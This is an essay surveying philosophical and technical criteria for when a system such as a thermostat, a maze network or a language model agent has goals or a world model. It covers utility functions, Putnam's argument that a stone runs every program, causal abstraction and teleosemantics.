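One of his examples is a rocket locked on to a target. It keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be, but a utility function has to specify this. If d is the distance by which the rocket misses, −d and −d² both give the highest utility to a direct hit. But suppose the choice is between a certain miss of 2 metres and a coin toss between a direct hit and a miss of 3 metres. The coin toss has the higher expected utility under −d (−1.5 against −2), but the certain miss does under −d² (−4 against −4.5). If the rocket only corrects its course, nothing about it determines which function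 is right.

A familiar reply is that other agents could exploit an agent that doesn't maximise utility. *agency is not a natural kind* answers this with an example based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. Suppose someone prefers a good legal career to a slightly worse one, but has no preference between a writing career and either legal career. This person might swap the good legal career for writing, then swap writing for the worse legal career, and end up worse off. They can avoid this by swapping only for something they strictly prefer.

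No utility function over the three careers fits that rule. The person refuses to leave writing for the good legal career, so writing must have at least as much utility as the good legal career. They also refuse to leave the worse legal career for writing, so the worse legal career must have at least as much utility as writing. Together, these imply that the worse legal career has at least as much utility as the good one, which contradicts the person's willingness to swap the worse one for the good one. A utility function that also depends on the person's starting point would work, but the essay points out that almost any behaviour maximises something in that sense. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also questions whether utility functions can represent human preferences.

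In a comment on *agency is not a natural kind*, Edward argues that these are problems for a theory of rationality, and that he can explain agency without mentioning utility. He is right that an agent doesn't need complete preferences, but several of the criteria use utility functions, so these problems affect them directly.

How serious this problem is depends on what the utility function is for. Maximum entropy goal-directedness uses one to predict behaviour and doesn't require the system to contain it. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* compares a utility function to a table of a program's inputs and outputs, and a goal-model to the program's code. The table can often be derived from the code, at least for a limited range of inputs. A utility function may therefore be good enough to predict behaviour in a limited range of situations, but the network may not contain a score for every outcome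 that an investigator could find by looking inside it.

Another commenter describes a system that has no utility function but still makes a decent agent. A *decision transformer* learns to predict actions from records of, for example, video games. To make it play, someone asks it which actions a player would take in a game that the player goes on to win. It doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to win. Suppose players made a common move 90% of the time and won half of those games, and made a rare move 10% of the time and won 80% of those. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the common move in a game that was won is

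(0.9 · 0.5) / (0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.8) ≈ 0.85.

The system will therefore usually make the worse move. A criterion based only on whether the system pursues winning efficiently would leave out the simple explanation for that choice.

Ngo admits that his proposal is incomplete because he doesn't know what a world model is. He is dissatisfied with defining one as anything that generates predictions of observations. He compares this to defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which leaves out how its members disagree and bargain. He suggests that a world model may consist of many partial models that sometimes conflict, and that the important question is how those conflicts are resolved into one prediction.

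*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also criticizes the lack of a precise definition of "world model" and proposes one based on the hidden variables that generate the data. Li and colleagues found different uses of "model" in work on human cognition, regulators, causal reasoning, reinforcement learning and sequence prediction. Their own definition is much more precise than anything Ngo offers, but it doesn't answer his question because it doesn't restrict how the network arrives at its model.

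### The test cases compared

The table applies four criteria to the five test cases. The two for goals are Orseau and colleagues' comparison of predictions and Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. The two for world models are Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, including its requirements that the model be learned and emergent, and Richens and colleagues' extraction procedure. An asterisk marks a verdict that could reasonably change with the analyst's choices.

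| Test case | Goal is the best predictor | Adapts to changed effects | World model is a step in the computation | World model can be extracted from performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Borderline* | No* | No* | No |
| Tic-tac-toe table | Yes* | No* | No* | No |
| Maze network | Yes* | No* | Unclear* | No |
| Language model agent | Yes* | Yes* | In part* | In part* |

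**Best prediction.** Physics predicts the stone's path better than a goal does. The thermostat is borderline, so the verdict depends on how the analyst weights the goal and the mechanism. The goal of winning is much shorter to state than a list of the tic-tac-toe table's moves, but it has little advantage over a short program that solves the game, if the analyst includes such a program among the devices. A goal predicts the maze network's behavior well if it can vary with the maze. The language model's instructions often predict its actions, but the analyst has to define its goal by results such as working code, not by the text it outputs.

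**Adaptation.** A stone on a hillside would not move differently if its movement had different effects. The thermostat, the tic-tac-toe table and the maze network don't adapt either, but each does if the analyst counts, respectively, the designer, the person who filled in the table or the training process as part of the system. The language model can adapt when someone tells it that a command has changed. Kenton and colleagues similarly note that humans are easy to test because an experimenter can explain the change in words. But the language model's parameters stay fixed, so an analyst could say that it has one unchanging policy that takes the explanation as an input. Abel and colleagues describe this choice about adaptivity.

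**A step in the computation.** The stone fails this criterion because it doesn't compute an output from an input. In many thermostats, a metal strip bends in proportion to the temperature. The strip contains a model of the temperature, but this model isn't learned, because the temperature is the input. A model of whether the room is too cold isn't emergent, because it can be read from the output. The thermostat passes if the analyst treats the temperature and whether the room is too cold as a single model, and considers a stage at which the device contains both. The tic-tac-toe table receives the whole position as its input, so a model of the board isn't learned. The table could pass with a model of a more complicated feature of the position if the analyst didn't test the probe on new positions. The maze network's input already shows where the cheese is, so the analyst would have to look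 for a model of something less obvious, such as the route to the cheese. Language models contain local models of some things, including the hidden states that Balcells and colleagues studied.

Richens and colleagues' procedure for extracting a world model from performance requires a system that can pursue many complex goals on request. The stone, the tic-tac-toe table and the maze network can't take requests. A thermostat can take requests only for a temperature, not for a choice between long sequences of events. A language model can take suitable requests, but the analyst has to choose which states and actions to ask about, and can't check whether the model is competent enough for the theorem to apply.

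Every entry without an asterisk is a "no". The criteria can rule out simple systems fairly firmly, but every "yes" depends on a choice that someone could reasonably have made differently.

### One concept or several

The columns about goals can differ from the columns about world models without either being wrong, because a system could have a goal without a world model. The clearest conflict is between the two criteria for goals, which give opposite results for both the tic-tac-toe table and the maze network.

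The goal of winning predicts the tic-tac-toe table's moves, and the table would keep making the same moves if the rules changed. But these facts don't conflict, and someone who knows both learns nothing more by being told whether the table "really" has a goal. As with the two meanings of "confirms", the puzzle disappears once we separate the two claims.

*agency is not a natural kind* makes a similar argument about agency as a whole. Parfit held that questions about whether someone is the same person over time are really questions about other facts, which "same person" usefully summarises. The essay likewise treats "agent" as a summary of facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. The summary works well for people but could mislead us about AI systems, where those facts may not occur together in the usual way. Edward replies that agency may be as natural a category as many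 concepts in biology, depending on what "natural kind" means. The author accepts that the term's meaning is unclear and that agency is a useful concept.

Some researchers already measure the properties separately. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, assess interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, and arranges systems in a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no ranking. The Sokoban network seems to plan, and a thermostat together with its designer adapts, so these two systems could be such a pair. To decide which is more of an agent, we would first have to decide how much each property matters.

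Some criteria have faults that others can correct, which supports the view that they are attempts at one unfinished concept. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' approach can't detect a goal in a system that makes only a single two-way choice, because its behaviour is already too short to compress. They also object that the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake an accident for a goal. They present their own definition as avoiding both problems. Yet they describe Ngo's earlier definition of a goal-directed system, which includes self-awareness and planning, as much stronger than they need. This suggests that the definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes.

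A proof that the properties must occur together in capable systems would be better evidence for a single concept. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models already connects adaptation to world models. A solution to the agent structure problem would also connect behaving like an agent to having an agent's parts.

The table fits this possibility, since the stone fails every test, the language model passes each at least in part, and the mixed results come from simpler systems. But five cases, chosen to range from plainly inert to hotly disputed, are weak evidence of a pattern. A capable system can also have some of the properties without the others. The chess network sometimes represents the winning line and then plays a different move, so an analyst who looks for a plan would attribute a different aim to it than one who looks at behaviour.

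## Whether the criteria exclude anything

A stone fails all four criteria compared in the previous section. Each restricts what an analyst may count as a goal or as an interpretation of a system's internal states. Without such restrictions, some natural criteria are trivial, because every system or nearly every system meets them.

If a fraction q of systems meet a criterion, learning that a particular system meets it provides −log₂ q bits of information, which is 1 bit when q is a half and 0 when q is 1. But criteria can be trivial to different degrees. Every object has some mass, yet saying that a stone has a mass of 3 kilograms is informative because most objects don't. Likewise, it would be a minor problem if every system had some goal, but much worse if every system had every goal, because then no attribution of a goal could be wrong.

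### Putnam's argument that a stone runs every program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. The simplest kind of automaton is a list of states with a rule for which state comes next. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, which alternate.

Suppose this automaton runs for seven steps while a stone lies on a hillside from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the stone slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let s₁ be the set of physical states the stone passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on.

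| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can count the stone as being in A whenever its physical state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in B whenever it belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆. The stone then goes through the sequence ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, including one that plays chess against itself. If having a goal or a world model is just a matter of running the right program, the stone has every goal and every world model.

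Some critics object that these groups of states are unnatural. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. He objects instead that Putnam's stone reproduces only a *trace*, the sequence of states from one run. A mapping must also hold for what would have happened under other conditions. If someone had kicked the stone at 12:03, it would have entered physical states that the mapping doesn't cover. Most automata also have states that a particular run never reaches. If the rules include "C leads to D", a system that implements them needs a physical state for C, and must go to D if anything puts it in C.

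Chalmers then shows that a system needs only a clock and a dial to meet this requirement. The clock goes through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's ticks stand for the states in the actual run. If that run never reaches state C, the analyst can let the first tick with the dial at 2 stand for C, the next tick for D, and so on. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

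Inputs make the task harder, because the mapping must also hold for inputs the system never received. But a system that records its inputs can still pass, since the analyst can use the record to work out which state the automaton would be in. Chalmers describes a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and a second machine that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second, even though the test for primes is entirely in the mapping and not in the machine.

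Chalmers solves this by using automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of component states. A system could pass by keeping records only if every part recorded the previous state of every other part. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this. Chalmers thinks such a system shouldn't count even if it were possible, but he leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

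In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by arguing that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite period, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers had conceded nearly as much, so the dispute is mainly about whether a trace is enough. A trace isn't enough for attributions to networks, because it doesn't show what a network would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Kenton and colleagues' test for adaptation requires much more than a trace.

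### A goal for every deterministic policy

If an observer can attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system, even knowing everything the system would do rules out very little. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume that the observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They ask whether an ideally rational agent with some goal and some beliefs would behave the same way.

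A *teleo-environment* represents this combination as an imagined environment that receives the system's actions. At each step it returns an observation and a signal indicating success or no success. The system receives only the observation. The optimal policy maximizes the probability of at least one success. The teleo-environment doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings, because it describes what the observer takes the system to believe.

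McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. To see why every deterministic policy qualifies, imagine an environment that compares each action with the one the policy would take. As long as they match, each action brings success with probability ½. After the first action that doesn't match, success can never occur again. A system that follows the policy forever is practically certain to succeed eventually. A system that first departs from it at the fourth action has had only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (½)³, or 7/8. Every other policy has some chance of making a forbidden move, so none does as well. (The environment also has to give every observation some probability. Otherwise, two policies could tie because they differ only in how they respond to something that never happens.)

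A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it. But a random policy can still be trivially optimal, since all policies are equally good when success is impossible.

The theorem applies to the maze network if the network always takes its most probable action. We can then say that the network wants success and believes that any move except the one it makes would make success permanently impossible. We can say the same of the tic-tac-toe table, and even of a stone if we treat lying still as an action.

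McGregor and colleagues show that, for a system without resource limits, requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly over time excludes none of these attributions. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes that success has not yet occurred.

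This assumption matters in one of their examples. A system succeeds at its first step with probability 0.9 and enters room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart, and it needs to take action A to succeed in X and action B to succeed in Y. The optimal action is B, because if the system is in X it has already succeeded, and a second success adds nothing. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning suggests A instead, because the system is probably in X.

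McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They see it as a challenge to anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. But they don't consider all attributions equally good, and they doubt that it would often be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. They say their framework lacks a way to tell which attributions are better or more natural. The framework therefore leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others.

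They suspect that the missing part involves limited resources. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives an example in which limited memory changes which policies can be uniquely optimal. In a simple version, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether the first has gone by. Only the second exit leads home. If the driver turns off with probability p at each exit, the chance of getting home is p(1 − p), which is highest when p = ½. Among policies that use no memory, the uniquely optimal one is therefore random. The example shows that resource limits affect which behaviour a goal can single out, but it doesn't yet show how to rank the attributions.

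The challenge to Orseau and colleagues also seems weaker than McGregor and colleagues suggest, because Orseau and colleagues penalise long descriptions. An environment that punishes every departure from a policy has to contain the whole policy, so a description that uses such an environment is no shorter than the policy itself.

### Separating goals from rationality

In these teleo-environments, the attributed agent is always perfectly rational. If it can also be irrational, the same behaviour fits any goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a function that turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

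Any policy π is compatible with any reward function, given a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. More observation doesn't rule this out, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete knowledge of the policy and the environment.

Suppose a woman plays chess fairly well but sometimes overlooks threats from knights. The first row of the table is the explanation most people would give, but the explanations in the other rows predict the same moves in every position.

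| Planner | Reward | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p: plans ahead but overlooks some knight threats | R: 1 for winning, −1 for losing | She wants to win but makes mistakes |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for the move she would make, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly these moves |
| Indifferent: returns these moves for any reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
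| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | She dislikes exactly these moves and always does what she dislikes |
| −p: plans as p would for the opposite reward | −R | She wants to lose but plays as if she wanted to win |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. They define the reversed planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so applying −p to −R gives p(R) for any p and R.

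The obvious response is that the first explanation is simpler than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann test this using Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward and output the policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself:

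K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant. A program that outputs the policy can also be turned into one that outputs any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c.

Together, these imply that a degenerate pair is at most 2c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. The reversed pair in the last row is also about as simple as the pair in the first row, since it adds only two minus signs.

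A preference for simplicity could still favour the sensible pair slightly if that pair's complexity were also close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for people it isn't, because an accurate description of human irrationality has to be very detailed. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so choosing one division into goals and mistakes adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. This part of the argument is a conjecture. If it is right and the sensible pair takes 100 bits more than a degenerate one, a prior of 2^(−ℓ) for descriptions of ℓ bits makes the degenerate one about 10³⁰ times as probable.

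The conjecture is less convincing for simpler systems. If a chess program consists of a search routine and a rule for scoring positions, the shortest description of its moves may well be those two components. Describing the degenerate pairs would then take the same information plus a few more instructions, so the sensible pair would have only a slightly shorter description.

All five pairs predict the same moves by the player, but the choice between them matters to anyone who uses the reward for something other than prediction. An assistant would help her win if it relied on the first row and help her lose if it relied on the last. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people want requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. They infer that humans share such assumptions, because people often agree about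 each other's goals and mistakes.

Someone who studies a network has an advantage here because they can inspect its mechanism. Finding one part of a chess network that scores positions and another that picks the highest score would be evidence against the indifferent planner, which doesn't use scores. It wouldn't show whether the network maximizes a score or minimizes its negative, because both produce the same choice. Maximum entropy goal-directedness has the same ambiguity, since it assigns equal values to a goal and its opposite.

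### Matching a network to any algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recognise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that looking inside the network brings back Putnam's problem. Interpretability researchers often want to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, and many rely on a theory of *causal abstraction*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends the theory as a common language and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

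In a small example of the method, a network receives two pairs of symbols and has to output 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The output is 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

The investigator needs an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that translates the activations in a layer into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for B₁ and others for B₂. Suppose the input is two circles followed by a star and a moon. B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the output is 0. The investigator runs the network on a second input whose second pair matches, copies the coordinates for B₂ from that run into the first run, translates the coordinates back into activations, and lets the network finish. Changing B₂ to 1 in the algorithm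 changes its output to 1, so the network passes this test if its output also becomes 1. The network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests it passes, and the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the network passes all of them.

The alignment map can also find variables that the network doesn't compute separately. In an example adapted from Geiger and colleagues, a circuit computes B₁ and the final answer C, each directly from the inputs, and has no separate component for B₂. B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and C are equal, so a map can replace C with a coordinate that records whether they are equal, and treat that coordinate as B₂. Changing this coordinate while B₁ stays fixed changes C, as the algorithm requires. Geiger and colleagues at first leave open whether such a circuit should count as implementing the algorithm.

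*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with no limits on φ, a network that solves a task matches *any* algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that in every layer, different inputs produce different activations, and each possible output can be produced by some activations. The theorem also requires a countable set of inputs and a network with enough room for the algorithm's variables.

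Roughly, the first assumption allows the map to recover the input from the activations and compute whatever the algorithm would compute from it. The second allows the map to select activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The activations play the same role as the record of inputs that let Chalmers's zero-output machine implement a test for primes.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used a small three-layer network trained on the matching task, with lists of four numbers as symbols. When they allowed only linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With a more flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about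 the variables' location disappeared. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random parameters.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first symbol and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% even with the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, because further tests suggested that the activations did contain the first symbol. So even when a suitable map exists in theory, it may be hard to learn in practice.

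They also tested language models from the Pythia series, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical input says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps could also align the algorithm with the smaller ones. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

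The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at about training step 3,000. With the most flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. With a linear map, accuracy rose along with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A high score with the flexible map is therefore almost no evidence of what the model has learned, though a high score with the linear map seems to be some.

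In another experiment, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared during the map's training. The problem was apparently that the map had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable in the model.

### Restricting the maps, goals and programs

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, goals or programs, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do when they require simple functions to connect activations with the world. This is one way to make precise the complaint that Putnam's states are unnatural. The restriction excludes most of the constructions above. A map from the states of a stone to a chess game has to contain a chess program, and an environment that makes an arbitrary policy optimal has to contain the policy, so neither is simple. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with language models, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy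 only on the fully trained model.

Restrictions can also exclude too much. According to Geiger and colleagues, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a way that linear maps can't separate. A symbol's identity determines the direction of a vector, and its position in the sequence determines the vector's order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues say nobody has found such a nonlinear variable in a trained large language model. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that some concepts in networks are nonlinear. Othello-GPT is a reason to be careful about both claims, because its model of the board seemed nonlinear until researchers labelled the discs differently. Restricting goals creates a similar problem, since a short list may leave out the right one.

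A deeper problem is that simplicity depends on the language of description. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of a person is the single symbol "0" and all the others are extremely long. Linearity also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we started from the coordinates produced by one of Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps, that map would become the simplest one possible.

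There is a reason to prefer linear maps for neural networks. Each layer starts with weighted sums, so it can immediately use any linear function of the previous layer's activations, while a nonlinear function may take several more layers to compute. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar justification from neuroscience, where researchers take linear decoding as a rough sign that other parts of the brain can easily read the information. Neither argument proves that a network uses only linear functions of its activations.

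Comparing systems also reduces the dependence on language. If the same class of maps is applied to a trained network and an untrained one, any bias in the choice of class affects both, so a large difference in accuracy has to come from training. Hewitt and Liang's control for probes uses the same idea, and Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have already applied it to causal abstraction. Testing maps on new names similarly exposes memorisation without the need to measure complexity.

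For goals, enough evidence can outweigh the choice of language, but only if the hypotheses are limited. When Orseau and colleagues' triangle ran in circles, describing it as a device took about 28 fewer bits than describing it as an agent. A language that made the agent description 28 bits shorter would close this gap. But if the triangle kept circling, the gap would grow with each lap and eventually exceed any fixed reduction the language provided.

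This works because the agents on their list could want only one of four balloons. If the list included every possible goal, it would include "run in circles", and the gap would stop growing. Armstrong and Mindermann's inequalities show the same thing for programs in general. The shortest planner-reward pair differs in length from the shortest description of the policy by at most a constant, however much behaviour we observe. With unlimited hypotheses, the choice of language can therefore determine the result permanently.

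This does the most harm with the reversed pair. If the two minus signs take ten bits to write, the usual prior makes "she wants to win" about a thousand times as likely as "she wants to lose". But in a language whose basic planner picks the lowest reward, "she wants to win" would need the minus signs instead, and the odds would be reversed. Observing more chess games could not correct the odds, because both explanations predict every move. Choosing between the explanations requires some other assumption, such as that people who play chess usually want to win.

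## What determines what a goal or a model is about

A criterion can show that a system has a goal or a world model without settling what that goal or model is about, which philosophers call its *content*. Suppose a metal strip inside a thermostat bends when it gets cold and closes an electrical contact, which sends current along a wire to the heater. We could read the closed contact as meaning "the room is too cold", "the strip is too cold" or "current is flowing in the wire". In normal use, all three are true at the same times. But if someone puts a candle under the thermostat in a freezing room, the contact opens, which is a mistake on the first reading but not on the other two.

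Goals have the same ambiguity. Suppose an agent has learned to fill a water tank, and a gauge on the tank reads "full" or "not full". The agent's goal could be to fill the tank or to make the gauge read "full". As long as the gauge works, both goals predict the same actions, so they get the same score for maximum entropy goal-directedness. A probe that decodes the state of the tank from the agent's activations also decodes the state of the gauge.

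When the gauge fails, the two goals can lead to different behavior, but they don't always. If the gauge sticks at "full" while the tank is half empty, an agent pursuing the reading will probably stop. An agent that wanted a full tank and trusted the gauge would stop too, so stopping doesn't show which goal the agent has. To tell them apart, an investigator has to let the agent discover the fault, for example by showing it the water level, and see whether it starts filling again.

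### Covariation with the world

The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever it varies with. Information theory measures this with the *mutual information* between a state S and a feature of the world Y:

I(S; Y) = Σ p(s, y) log₂ [p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y))].

Suppose the room is cold half the time, and the strip's state matches the room's except for random errors 10% of the time. The contact always matches the strip, so it carries a full bit about the strip but only 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, about the room. In general, if the room affects the contact only through the strip, the contact can't carry more information about the room than about the strip. Saying that a state is about whatever it covaries with most therefore favours its nearest cause, which here is the strip, and the contact never misrepresents the strip.

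Covariation can't justify saying that the contact is about the room and sometimes misfires, because the misfires covary with their causes too. The contact opens when the room is warm or a candle is burning underneath, so if its content is whatever opens it, the content is "warm room or nearby candle", and the contact is correct when the candle opens it. Covariation also can't explain thoughts about things that don't exist. *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* gives the example of Santa Claus, whom a brain can represent although he has never caused anything in it.

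Abram Demski's essay *Teleosemantics!* adds that mutual information is symmetric. The room carries as much information about the thermostat as the thermostat does about the room, but nobody thinks the room is about the thermostat. Demski also considers a more complex version that interprets all of a system's states together by finding the correspondence that best fits the world, like sliding a transparent map over a landscape until the features line up. He objects that a correspondence can fit well by accident, and that beliefs can fit badly because they are false. For example, a blindfolded person who thinks they are in London but is in Paris could have a detailed mental map of their surroundings that is entirely wrong.

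A defender could reply that the person's many accurate beliefs from earlier years still determine which interpretation is best. Demski doubts that they necessarily do, and dislikes making the meaning of each belief depend on all the others.

### Function and history

*Teleosemantics* holds that a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a version of it in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

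The standard example in teleosemantics is a frog that snaps at small dark spots. Evolution favoured this response because the spots were usually flies, so the frog's visual state is about flies. If the frog snaps at a thrown pellet, the state is false, even though the pellet caused it in the usual way. Teleosemantics can therefore account for error, which covariation can't.

*Teleosemantics!* drops the emphasis on biology and defines a symbol's meaning as what someone or something has optimized the symbol to reflect accurately. On this account, a map is about the land, and not the reverse, because a mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the land. Demski's later essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* applies the theory to language models. It traces a model's purposes to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusted its parameters, then to the people who designed that procedure, and finally to the evolution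 that produced those people.

But a system's history can leave its content as ambiguous as its behaviour does. Nearly every small dark spot that mattered to the frog's ancestors was a fly, so selection for catching flies was also selection for catching spots. Training can make this worse. If the tank-filling agent got its reward from the gauge, the water affected the changes to its parameters only through the gauge's reading. We can't infer the agent's goal from its designers' intention that it fill the tank, because networks sometimes learn goals their designers did not intend.

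The best-known objection is a thought experiment in which particles in a swamp form, by coincidence, an exact copy of a living man. The copy, Swampman, talks about Paris just as the man would, but no process has selected or trained anything in his brain. If content depends on history, his thoughts are not about Paris or anything else.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two meanings of "optimized". A thing is *historically* optimized if some process made it fit a purpose, and *structurally* optimized if assuming that it fits the purpose predicts its features well. On the structural version, Swampman's thoughts have content because they match the world as well as anyone's, but atoms of gas that happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant also have meaning. Demski finds both versions defensible, though he considers his discussion too loose for firm conclusions. He suggests that even on the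 historical version, Swampman's thoughts might soon acquire content, because his brain would start correcting them against what he saw.

James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the essay, would avoid both problems by looking at how a system's parts work together. In a frog, the visual system produces a state and the motor system uses it to aim the tongue. Swampman has parts that play these roles, and the gas does not. Diacoumis concedes that several parts might use the same state for different purposes, which would leave its content undetermined.

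The philosopher David Papineau replies that teleosemantics only has to explain the actual world, just as water is H₂O even though some other liquid *could* have behaved just like it. This reply works better for people than for software, where duplicates with different histories are easier to imagine. Suppose two teams each train a simple tank controller with only a few parameters. One team takes the reward from a gauge and the other from people who look into the tank, and both end up with the same parameters. According to the historical version of teleosemantics, the controllers may have different goals, but they will do the same thing in every situation. Someone who already knows the mechanism therefore can't predict a controller's behavior any better by learning its history. The history may still help determine which of the controller's actions are faults, which someone repairing it needs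 to know.

### Contribution to survival

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines *semantic information*, or meaningful information, as the information about its environment that a system needs to maintain its own existence. The definition is meant to apply to any physical system and not to depend on the system's past.

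Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test is to scramble the information and check whether the system becomes less viable. Let p(x₀, y₀) be the joint probability of the system's state x₀ and the environment's state y₀ at the start. The investigator chooses a later time τ and a *viability function* V, which measures the extent to which the system still exists at that time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's states, because a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in any small set of states, such as those in which an organism is alive.

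A full scramble replaces p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀)p(y₀). The system and the environment are each as likely as before to be in any given state, but neither now carries information about the other. The value of the information is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

The value over a year is high for birds that remember where they hid food, because a bird moved to a random forest couldn't find its food and would be more likely to die. Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year, so the value for rocks is very low. It is also low for hurricanes over an hour, because a hurricane is about as likely to persist over one stretch of warm ocean as over another.

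Partial scrambles then identify which information matters. The investigator chooses a function φ that sorts the environment's states into groups, and lets the system's state depend only on the group:

p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀)).

The investigator picks the grouping that preserves the least mutual information while leaving viability unchanged. The information that remains is semantic. The content of a state x₀ is the distribution p̂(y₀ | x₀), which gives the probability of each environment state given x₀ after scrambling with the chosen grouping.

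In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, at place 3, and knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It can eat food in its own place or an adjacent one, so it can reach food in places 2, 3 and 4 immediately. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, which takes about 1.37 bits. The rest of its information is meaningless by this definition. The state we would naturally read as "the food is in place 2" has the content "the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, with probability ⅓ each".

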